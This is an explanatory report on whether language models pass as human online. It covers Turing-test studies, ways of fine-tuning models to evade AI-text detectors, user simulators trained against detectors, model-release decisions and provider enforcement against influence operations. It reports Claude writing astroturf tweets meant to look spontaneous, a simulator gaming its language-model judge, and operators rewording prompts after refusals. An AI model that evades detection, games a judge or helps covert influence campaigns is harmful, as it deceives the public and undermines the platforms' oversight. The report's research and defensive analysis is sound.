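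By the 50% standard, GPT-4o clearly failed the Collective Turing Test and Llama 3 came close to passing. Neither model had to answer a judge's questions, which was central to Turing's proposal.

### When the judge can ask questions

Jones and Bergen let judges ask questions. Each judge held two text conversations at once on a split screen, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes decided which one they thought was human. The researchers ran 1,023 of these games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. They gave some models a detailed persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture, and gave others little more than an instruction to seem human. A third experiment, with 205 online workers, lasted 15 minutes. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human.

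| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
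| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games across both groups, so judges chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A model playing a well-chosen character can fit their idea of a person better than a real student who is just answering questions. The human participants had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled the model with the same instructions.

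Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall score fell to 36%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen observes that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so. This limitation is a small obstacle for an influence operator, because one person can write a persona quickly.

Most judges relied on small talk, which occurred in 61% of games. Few typed something bizarre or tried to make the model disregard its instructions. Those who did were the most accurate, but they may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly; models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at the task.

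The students did somewhat better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life. If so, a model might struggle to pass as human in a community whose members share a lot of local knowledge. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a version of this idea in Finland in May 2026. They expected Finnish judges to do well, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Each judge questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 for 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

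The model passed under the rule the researchers had set in advance, which required only that the judges' score not differ significantly from chance. A small sample makes that rule easy to meet. With 36 verdicts, the results are consistent with guessing, but also with judges who are right about two thirds of the time.

Half of the judges looked at language first, and they often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. When judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings, and apparently better still when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, although this last result fell just short of statistical significance. The good judges in the Collective Turing Test had named formality and missing slang as their best clues, but looking for slang misleads judges when a model has learned to use it.

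People can still often identify smaller models in a lively group chat. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people into chat rooms of four with agents running on open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. After three minutes, everyone had to name the humans in the room. The researchers report 72% accuracy for the human judges, though half of the participants the judges named as human were models. The people wrote about five words per message. The agents wrote messages more than three times as long, sent about three and a half times as many, and made half as many spelling mistakes. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, so a general audience might have done worse.

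The newest model in any of these tests is ChatGPT 5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The Collective Turing Test used models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a model released in 2026. Newer models may well be more convincing, but greater capability does not guarantee it. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 with the same persona, although its conversations were longer and a different group of people judged them.

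### Four days on a private network

An influence operation would need its personas to go undetected for longer than 15 minutes. For *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) let people and bots discuss politics in three rounds of four days each on a private server running Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the team modelled its ten personas on earlier human-assisted bot accounts that had successfully spread misinformation. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat.

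After each round, participants said which accounts they thought were bots. They were right 42% of the time. The persona affected their answers much more than the model did. This surprised Paul Brenner, the senior researcher, who had expected the smaller Llama 2 to be weaker. Short social media posts did little to expose its limits.

However, the 36 people in the experiment were also playing personas, which the researchers had written in the same way as the bots' instructions. Judges therefore had to distinguish bots from people playing a part, which is harder than distinguishing them from people expressing their own opinions.

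In a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues tested 1,095 people who could read posts but not take part. These readers saw the first five replies in each of two threads from the experiment and clicked on the ones they thought bots had written. They were also right 42% of the time. The equal scores don't show whether taking part helps, because the readers judged single posts, while the original participants judged accounts they had known for days, and the two groups made different patterns of errors.

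A score of 42% sounds worse than tossing a coin, but a coin is the right comparison only when humans and bots are equally common or the judge gives both answers equally often. If a share *b* of the replies come from bots, and a judge who is guessing calls a share *q* of them bots, the expected score is

*bq* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)

If bots write 80% of the replies and a reader clicks on a random 35% of all the replies to mark them as bots, the reader will be right 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 41% of the time. Bots wrote 85% of the responses in the Mastodon experiment overall, though their share of the first five replies may have differed. The survey also counted every reply that a reader did not click as a "human" answer, so a hurried reader would have missed many bots. The 42% result shows that people failed to notice most of the bots, but not that the bots seemed more human than the people.

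Readers reported feeling less comfortable with posts they believed came from bots. Radivojevic and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. But the readers rated their comfort after deciding which posts were artificial, so the decision may have caused their unease, rather than the writing.

### Plausible text and realistic behaviour

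To deceive readers, a post may only need to be something a person could have written. A researcher simulating a social network also needs the simulated users to behave like real ones.

The Collective Turing Test could not measure this, because it used a real thread to fix who spoke, to whom and at what length, and the models supplied only the words. On Mastodon, 30 bots wrote 2,566 responses, about 86 each, while 36 people wrote 459, about 13 each. Even if every post sounded natural, anyone studying how arguments spread on this network would have been observing a group whose typical member posted far more than people do.

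Münker and colleagues compared simulated users with the real people they were meant to copy. They collected posts by American and German legislators on X from the first half of 2023, together with ordinary users' replies, and kept the most active users. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, then wrote new posts as the politicians and new replies as the ordinary users. Software, rather than human judges, compared each generated text with what the person had really written.

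Besides missing each person's style, the English replies often had the wrong emotional tone. When the model was given only examples, the sentiment of its replies had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For irony, the correlation was 0.17. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.59 and 0.38. A reader might accept any single reply as human, but a simulation built from these replies would often show people responding cheerfully to posts that had actually angered them.

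The German results were much worse. Replies based on examples were almost twice as long as the real ones, and even fine-tuning produced replies that were far from the originals in meaning. Münker and colleagues had only 185,000 German replies, compared with 17.8 million in English. The software they used to measure emotion was also trained on English, so its German scores are unreliable. They conclude that researchers should test a simulation in the language and setting where they plan to use it.

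Münker and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 98% of the time in English and about 70% in German. Even the English program could predict many false replies in practice, because half the posts in the test had been answered, while real users answer very few of the posts they see. Suppose someone replies to one post in a hundred, and the program is wrong on 2.2% of both answered and unanswered posts. Among 100 posts, it will correctly predict about one reply and wrongly predict about two. Roughly two thirds of the simulated user's replies would then go to posts that the real person had passed over. The researchers also had to assume that users who did not reply had chosen not to, though many had probably never seen the post.

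The benchmark is a strict test of a weak model, and it covers only single replies. Even so, human judges could not have revealed these errors, because a judge who reads a thread cannot know that the real person would have stayed silent. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Llama 3 70B for simulations because readers found its threads harder to recognise. This suggests that its text is plausible, but a researcher would still have to check whether its simulated users argue, agree and fall silent as often as real ones do.

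## How training changes the ability to sound human

Most of the models in those tests were assistant models, trained to be polite, balanced and thorough, while people arguing online are often none of these. Base models have not had this training, and fine-tuning on real posts can reverse some of its effects. Training can therefore affect how human a model sounds more than the persona in its prompt does.

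### What assistant training rewards

In one common method of training assistants, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If the model is asked to comment on a county's plan to close its clinic on Sundays, a rater will probably choose a courteous paragraph that weighs staffing costs against patients' needs over "good luck getting seen on a monday then", even though the second would fit in better on the county forum.

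This method also narrows the range of answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that already have a high probability under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not remove this preference for conventional answers, and training can exaggerate it. If seven in ten raters prefer a balanced paragraph, a model scores highest by writing one every time.

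Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks, and estimated how many answers with different content the 16 contained. The base model gave about 3.4 and the finished assistant models about 1.8. Vocabulary did not shrink in the same way, because the assistant models expressed the same content in varied wording. A hundred simulated participants running on such a model could therefore all make the same point without repeating one another's sentences.

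The narrowing often helps users of an assistant, because some of the lost variety is wrong answers. In story-writing, the number of different answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but another language model judged the assistant models' stories better in more than 97% of comparisons.

Ratings cause only part of the convergence. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers had already converged strongly after the first stage of assistant training, in which a model learns from sample answers and nobody compares answers. Base models showed the same convergence on some prompts. The choice of samples also matters. One version of Olmo 3, which learned from the writing of only two other models, lost 62% of its variety at this stage, while a version trained on more varied samples ended the stage with 38% less variety than the base model.

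Assistant training also changes a model's grammar. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which assistant models used present participial clauses ("..., making the clinic vital to the county") two to five times as often as people did. They also used more nouns made from verbs, such as "closure" where a person might write "close". Base versions of Llama imitated human text better. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), none of seven assistant models produced a human-like mix of linguistic features, even with three human examples in the prompt.

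Some artificial habits don't come from assistant training. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared sixteen models' replies with people's replies to the same messages. All sixteen models, including the base models, reused more of the previous message's words than people did.

The effect extends beyond style to behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 208,021 people taking part in psychology experiments, with tasks such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. It measures how much probability each model gave to what each person did. Base models predicted people's behaviour better than their assistant versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those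 trained to reason step by step. But it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 across four generations of Qwen, a Chinese model family, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) concluded instead that assistant training does not make stylistic divergence worse. It compared four base models with their assistant versions and found no statistically significant increase. That conclusion is too strong for the data, because divergence rose in three of the four pairs, in one case nearly thirteenfold. A test that does not find a rise that large significant could easily miss a real effect.

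### Raising the probability of real posts

Fine-tuning on real posts pulls a model in the other direction. The developer collects *N* real replies together with the threads they answered. Call the first thread *T*₁ and its real reply *y*₁, and so on. Training adjusts the model's parameters, *θ*, to make this average as large as possible:

*J*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) × [log *P*(*y*₁ | *T*₁) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *T*₂) + … + log *P*(*y*ₙ | *T*ₙ)]

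Each *P* is the probability of a whole reply, calculated word by word as before. Nothing in *J* rewards courtesy or completeness, so a rude reply that somebody posted counts as much as a thoughtful one. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so *J* heavily penalizes a model that assigns almost no probability to a common kind of reply.

The invented figures below show the effect on replies about the clinic, sorted into five types.

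| Type of reply | Real users | Assistant model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced explanation | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| Brief agreement or disagreement | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Angry complaint | 25% | 4% | 22% |
| Joke or sarcasm | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Off-topic remark | 15% | 2% | 13% |

If we score only the type of reply, using natural logarithms, *J* rises from −2.55 to −1.56. Its maximum is −1.54, which it reaches when the model's percentages equal the real ones. Most of the gain comes from complaints, jokes and off-topic remarks, which the assistant model hardly ever wrote.

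Researchers often convert *J* to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power −*J*. Perplexity falls as the model gives real text a higher probability. Here it drops from 12.9 to 4.7.

A lower perplexity means that the model's replies, taken together, look more like real ones, but the model may still not be sarcastic in a thread where a particular person would have been.

### The Computational Turing Test

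Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, compared these approaches using software instead of human judges. They took real replies from X, Bluesky and the politics forum on Reddit, and had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to the same messages, imitating the same users. (The Bluesky "users" were clusters of similar accounts.) For each model, they trained a detector on that model's replies and an equal number of human ones, so guessing would score 50%.

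The researchers tested five set-ups, each adding something to the one before.

| Set-up | Effect on the detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction to reply | Starting point |
| Adds a description of the user's persona | Little change, sometimes slightly higher |
| Adds ten of the user's past replies | 2 to 6 points lower |
| Adds related posts by the user | A further 2 to 10 points lower |
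| Adds fine-tuning | Lower for some assistant models, higher for some base models |

When the models had only the persona description, the detector was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. With each model's best set-up, the detector's accuracy was usually about 10 points lower, and for base models it was mostly between 75% and 85%. Replies on X were the hardest to detect.

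Base models did better than assistant models throughout. Only two of the nine models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were tested in both base and assistant versions, so the most direct comparison rests on two pairs, but it agrees with the studies of style and behaviour. Size did not help, as the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than the one with 8 billion, and was sometimes easier.

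A well-chosen persona can convince human judges but does little to help a model evade a detector. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human twice as often when it had a persona. Detectors, however, pick up statistical regularities such as average word length, which a paragraph about someone's interests does little to change. Binz and colleagues also found that adding a participant's age, education and other details barely improved predictions of what that individual would do.

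The same difference helps explain why people in the Collective Turing Test identified the human thread only 61% of the time, while software did much better here. Even in the best set-ups, the most persistent differences between the models' replies and people's were in toxicity and in how they expressed positive or negative feeling.

Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and matching what the real person said. They scored how close each generated reply was in meaning to the real one, where 1 means identical. The median score fell between the persona set-up and the set-up that was hardest to detect, from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

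In a further experiment, each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every message. The researchers picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply, and separately the one that a classifier rated most human. The two methods chose the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. This suggests that matching the real reply's meaning and sounding human are nearly unrelated, so that improving one does little for the other. Pagan and colleagues instead take the result as further evidence that the two goals compete, but if they did, the methods should have agreed less often than chance.

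This is still a serious problem for a researcher simulating particular people, but an influence operator has no real reply to match.

### Fine-tuning for a few dollars

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, approached the question as a moderately skilled operator might. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, using four assistant models from OpenAI and Meta. They then fine-tuned each model on either 800 or 2,000 real tweets from 2019 on random topics. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took between 10 minutes and three hours. (The paper calls the models "base" before this step, but all four had already had assistant training.)

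Fine-tuning removed most of the obvious differences between machine-written and human tweets. The score for each feature is the probability that a machine-written tweet has more of it than a human one, minus the probability that it has less. For emojis, GPT-4o scored 0.92 before fine-tuning, meaning that its tweets nearly always had more, and 0.05 afterwards. The score for length fell from 0.60 to 0.08. Fine-tuning overcorrected the use of hashtags, moving the score from 0.26 to −0.29, so the model went from using too many to using too few.

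Dawkins and colleagues tested the tweets with several detectors. The table compares one that they trained on each model's own output with GPTZero, a commercial product that was not trained on that output. The models wrote each tweet from a description of a topic and a point of view. The fine-tuned versions were trained on 2,000 tweets.

| Model | Trained detector, before → after | GPTZero, before → after |
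|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% → 83.8% | 82.2% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% → 80.3% | 91.2% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% → 74.1% | 97.1% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% → 71.6% | 94.5% → 49.4% |

GPTZero did no better than chance at detecting text from the fine-tuned model. The trained detector still caught much of it, but training it required labelled output from that same model, which a real operator would keep private.

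The researchers therefore tried detectors trained on other models' output. A detector trained on tweets GPT-4o wrote before fine-tuning was right only 50% of the time on tweets the model wrote afterwards. Training on output from a more similar model worked better. On tweets from a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on 800 tweets, a detector trained on that model's own output scored 86.4%, and one trained on output from a version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets scored 78.2%. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection is not feasible even with access to closely related models. A drop of eight points does not justify that conclusion, although outside a laboratory a defender would rarely have access to such a similar model.

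People also found the fine-tuned model's tweets harder to tell from human ones. When 250 online workers labelled tweets as human or machine-written, their accuracy was 61.2% for GPT-4o and 53.9% for its fine-tuned version.

### Why the studies disagree about fine-tuning

Pagan and colleagues describe fine-tuning as unreliable and sometimes harmful, while Dawkins and colleagues found it the most effective step. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) supports the latter finding. The researchers gave Qwen3 8B, an assistant model, three of a user's earlier replies and had it answer political tweets as that user, in English and German. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples in each language from other users, so that it learned how people on X reply in general.

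The fine-tuned replies were closer to the human ones on every measure. Without fine-tuning, the model used unusual numbers of conjunctions, a sign of overly complex sentences, and sounded too cheerful. The team also trained software to sort texts into three groups: human, fine-tuned and not fine-tuned. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of a group's texts that the software finds with how often it is right when it assigns a text to that group. A perfect score is 1. In English, the best version of the software scored 0.80 on replies written before fine-tuning and 0.64 on the fine-tuned ones. In German, the scores were 0.83 and 0.69.

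| Study | Models before fine-tuning | What the prompt held without fine-tuning | Detection after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | Base and assistant | Persona, ten past replies, related posts | Lower for some assistant models, higher for some base models |
| Dawkins and colleagues | Assistant only | Topic and point of view | Accuracy down 15 to 28 points |
| Münker and colleagues | Assistant only | Three past replies | F1 down 0.14 to 0.16 |

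Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting model. Fine-tuning removes assistant habits, and base models have few of these. In Pagan and colleagues' results, the models that gained from fine-tuning were mainly assistant models, as one would expect from the other two studies.

The measured benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the baseline. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, after past replies and related posts had already reduced detection. Dawkins and colleagues started from a bare description of a topic, which left far more room for improvement. They also gave GPT-4o a real tweet and asked for ten variations, which alone cut the trained detector's accuracy to 86.7%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o lowered accuracy by about 15 points from that level, compared with 28 points from the bare-description baseline.

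The tasks also differed. A tweet supporting Brexit can resemble any of thousands of real tweets, but Pagan and colleagues wanted replies in the style of one user.

Pagan and colleagues and Dawkins and colleagues got similar results when they trained detectors on the model's own output. The detectors scored 75% to 85% on Pagan and colleagues' base models at their best, and 72% to 84% on Dawkins and colleagues' fine-tuned tweets. The comparison is only rough, because the data and detectors differed. Pagan and colleagues conclude from such a detector that machine text remains "clearly distinguishable", while Dawkins and colleagues call fine-tuned text "virtually undetectable in a real-world scenario" when detectors have not been trained on the model's output. A proper test would take the base and assistant versions of one model, fine-tune both on the same posts, and compare them with and without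 past replies in the prompt.

### Models trained to play the user

Some researchers now train models specifically to imitate users. Most of this work concerns people talking to chatbots, because developers want realistic simulated customers for testing their assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to write the person's messages instead of the chatbot's replies, given a short summary of what the person wanted and the conversation so far.

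Pangram, a commercial detector, gave real users' messages an average score of 90% for being human. Assistant models told to act as users, and to make occasional typos, scored between 0% and 3%. UserLM-8b scored 80%.

The assistant models also behaved like assistants. They seldom ended a conversation, and in 20% to 60% of test cases they started answering the question they were supposed to ask. They were easier to steer onto a different subject. Smallville's Isabella was similarly easy to sway, and accepted almost every suggestion for her party.

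Naous and colleagues got better results by starting from a base model instead of an assistant model. On conversations from a separate collection, the version built on the 8-billion-parameter assistant model had a perplexity of 27, while the one built on the base model was below 15. This seems to conflict with Pagan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning could make base models easier to detect. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Naous and colleagues adjusted every parameter using over a million examples, while Pagan and colleagues used a method that changes only a small part of the model.

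A more realistic simulated user can change the result of an experiment. A GPT-4o assistant completed 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of that drop reflects the vaguer, more scattered way real people explain themselves, but the simulator may also have caused part of it, because UserLM-8b often added demands that were not part of the task.

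Gul, Laban and colleagues tried to correct this with UserLM-2.0, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). After ordinary fine-tuning, they rewarded the model both for conveying everything the user wanted and for passing as human to a detector, which they retrained periodically as the model changed. They scored conversations in three ways. The first column below gives the share of conversations that at least one of three detectors rated as probably human. The second gives the average "human" score from the strictest detector, which was trained against that simulator. A conversation counted as usable if it passed the first test, stayed on task and ended properly.

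| Simulated user | Passed at least one detector | Score from its own detector | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI assistant model | 10.2% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 50.2% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 after fine-tuning only | 68.2% | 25.3% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 71.8% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is by far the most useful of these simulators, but the extra training mostly taught it to stay on task. Its score from a detector trained on its output fell from 25.3% to 9.4%, so a defender with samples of that output could recognise it more easily than before the extra training. GPT-5.6-Sol, a far larger and more capable model, was easy to spot on either measure.

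Work on simulating forum users is more relevant to influence operations. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write as specific Reddit users, given samples of their past comments. During training, a larger language model compared each generated comment with the real one and rated which was more likely to be real. The researchers then showed people a user's history and both comments. After ordinary fine-tuning, people picked the model's comment as the real one 41% of the time. After the extra training with the larger model's ratings, they picked it 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. However, judges found the Reddit comments difficult, and the researchers advise treating the result only as evidence of a broad trend.

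This training did not reduce how closely the comments matched what the users had really said, which is evidence against a general trade-off between sounding human and being accurate. But accuracy had little room to fall, since one version of the model scored 3.3 out of 100 for matching the content of the real Reddit comments.

Gul and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewarding naturalness as judged by a language model worked worse than not rewarding it at all. Only 14% to 25% of the resulting conversations passed a detector, compared with 42% without the reward. The simulator had learned to produce what the judge scored highly, which was not what real users do. Wang and colleagues measured success mainly with people and another language model, and did not report a test with a trained detector, so their simulator might fool readers and still be easy for software to recognise.

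Other projects try to model the thoughts and feelings behind a user's words. *UserLM-R1* (2026) has the model reason about the user's decisions before writing. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to describe a user's beliefs and emotions first and then write a reply that fits them. In a study with 111 participants, its replies were the most similar to the participants' own. However, when Gul and colleagues had a version of HumanLM play the user in conversations with a chatbot, only 1.4% of its conversations passed a detector. The model had learned from people giving opinions, and its skill at imitating them did not carry over to imitating people asking for help.

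Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a specific person is well suited to impersonating that person, and could be used for large-scale fraud. Naous and colleagues, who released UserLM-8b for anyone to download, warn that it may be more likely than assistant models to produce abusive text. They built it from a base model, so it probably lacks the safety training that assistant models receive.

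## How release decisions determine who can use the simulation

When developers choose how to release a model, they also decide how much control to keep over its use. Naous and colleagues put UserLM-8b online for anyone to download, so they could warn people against misusing it but could not stop them. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI could have refused them access, read the data they sent or deleted the fine-tuned model.

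### Four ways to offer a model

A developer can offer a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT, where a person types into a website or app. It can also let customers' software send prompts to a hosted model and collect the replies. Some developers will fine-tune a hosted model on a customer's examples but keep the new version on their own machines. A developer can also publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download.

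| Arrangement | What the provider can refuse | What it can see | What it can change or withdraw | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Requests and users | Conversations and account details | The model, its instructions and any account | Where users post the text |
| Hosted model reached by software | Requests and customers | Prompts and replies, but often not the person behind them | The model and any customer's access | What the customer's software does with the replies |
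| Hosted fine-tuning | Training files, and requests to the new version | The training examples, then prompts and replies | The fine-tuned version | The purpose of harmless-looking examples |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing after release | Nothing after release | Only its own copy and future versions | Everything users do with their copies |

Suppose somebody wants the retired nurse from Ohio to comment on the clinic. In a chat product, the provider sees a request for one post, which could come from a novelist, a designer testing a forum or an influence operator. If software runs the nurse for months, the provider sees more, because each prompt contains her biography, the thread and her retrieved memories. But the provider may still not know who is behind the requests, because the customer may be a company passing them on from its own users, or they may come from a thief. Anthropic's *Detecting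 and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who used one victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks.

When a provider hosts fine-tuning, it can inspect the training file, but the file may contain nothing objectionable. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary tweets, which made the political tweets it generated much harder to detect. A provider screening for propaganda would probably have approved the training file.

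### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the model that the Harvard student used to write comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme. It had trained four versions, with between 124 million and about 1.5 billion parameters, but at first it published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company used these nine months to study each size before releasing the next and to give others time to prepare.

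Four outside organisations studied unreleased versions of GPT-2 under legal agreements or through a secure connection. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and demonstrated this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

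The company also watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but nobody writing code to do it, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues noted that these people seemed to know little about machine learning. They also warned that states are much harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with language models.

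By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student at the Technical University of Munich also built one but decided not to publish it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable.

The delay gave researchers time for useful work, but it is hard to tell whether it prevented any misuse. Smaller versions were available throughout, and OpenAI found nobody misusing those either. That suggests GPT-2 was too unreliable for operators to find it worth using, in which case withholding the largest version would have prevented little misuse.

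Several other developers copied the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, held back the larger versions of their text generator, GROVER. OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, keeping the model on its own computers and at first giving few people access. It later loosened those limits. By the time *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* appeared, other developers had published models that were only slightly less capable, with no restrictions on use.

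Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secret until the last stage. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, put 30,000 machine-written posts on 4chan. He did not need any provider's permission because he started with GPT-J, an open-weight model. He fine-tuned it on a published collection of 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the site's politics board, which Fortune (2022) describes as a hub for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism.

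Kilcher's first bot appeared to post from the Seychelles. Some users suspected a bot, while others blamed undercover government officials. According to The Next Web, the best clue was that it left many replies with no text. People on the board did this too, but they usually attached a picture, which the bot could not do. Kilcher switched it off after 48 hours. Most users had not noticed that nine more bots had been running for the past day. Together the bots had written over 15,000 replies in that time, more than a tenth of everything posted on the board. He improved them and ran them for another day.

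Kilcher then published the fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, with code for running it on a server. He did not publish the code that posted to 4chan. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reports that Hugging Face hurriedly built a way to restrict access to the model and soon afterwards disabled it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning Kilcher's actions.

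Kilcher replied that nobody had shown actual harm, and that anyone could do the same with GPT-2 or GPT-J. He pointed out that most websites require users to log in, which would have stopped his method of posting, and that even 4chan had eventually blocked him. The Gradient answered that a finished model saved imitators a lot of work. The project had taken Kilcher about three months. He could also have sent the model only to researchers who asked for it, as he did with the records of his bots' conversations.

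Kilcher was right that an imitator would still need accounts on most other sites, which was a reason to expect limited harm. But the expectation of limited harm didn't justify letting everyone download the model. Researchers who wanted it for work on detecting hate speech could have requested a copy.

### What providers of hosted models can stop

The main providers now have rules against political deception. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and Anthropic prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Providers enforce these rules by training models to refuse prohibited requests, checking customers' identities and locations, monitoring use and banning accounts.

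Companies' models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests, and an operator needs only one that will comply. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any trick to get round its safeguards.

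Political astroturfing is harder to refuse than extremism because the posts are usually unobjectionable. One user in Kenya had Anthropic's model, Claude, write tweets in batches of 50, some praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same user promoted shops in the same way. A model that refused all such work would also refuse honest marketing firms and campaign volunteers. But this user said outright that the tweets should look like spontaneous public comment, and Anthropic's account indicates that Claude wrote them anyway.

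In two other cases Claude did refuse, but the operations continued. An operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources. That refusal may have protected the people who would have been named. In Malaysia, Claude refused parts of a commercial election-manipulation project, and the customer proposed milder wording and kept building.

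OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a clearer example of an operator continuing elsewhere after a refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched for hashtags from the status report and found matching posts that almost nobody had viewed.

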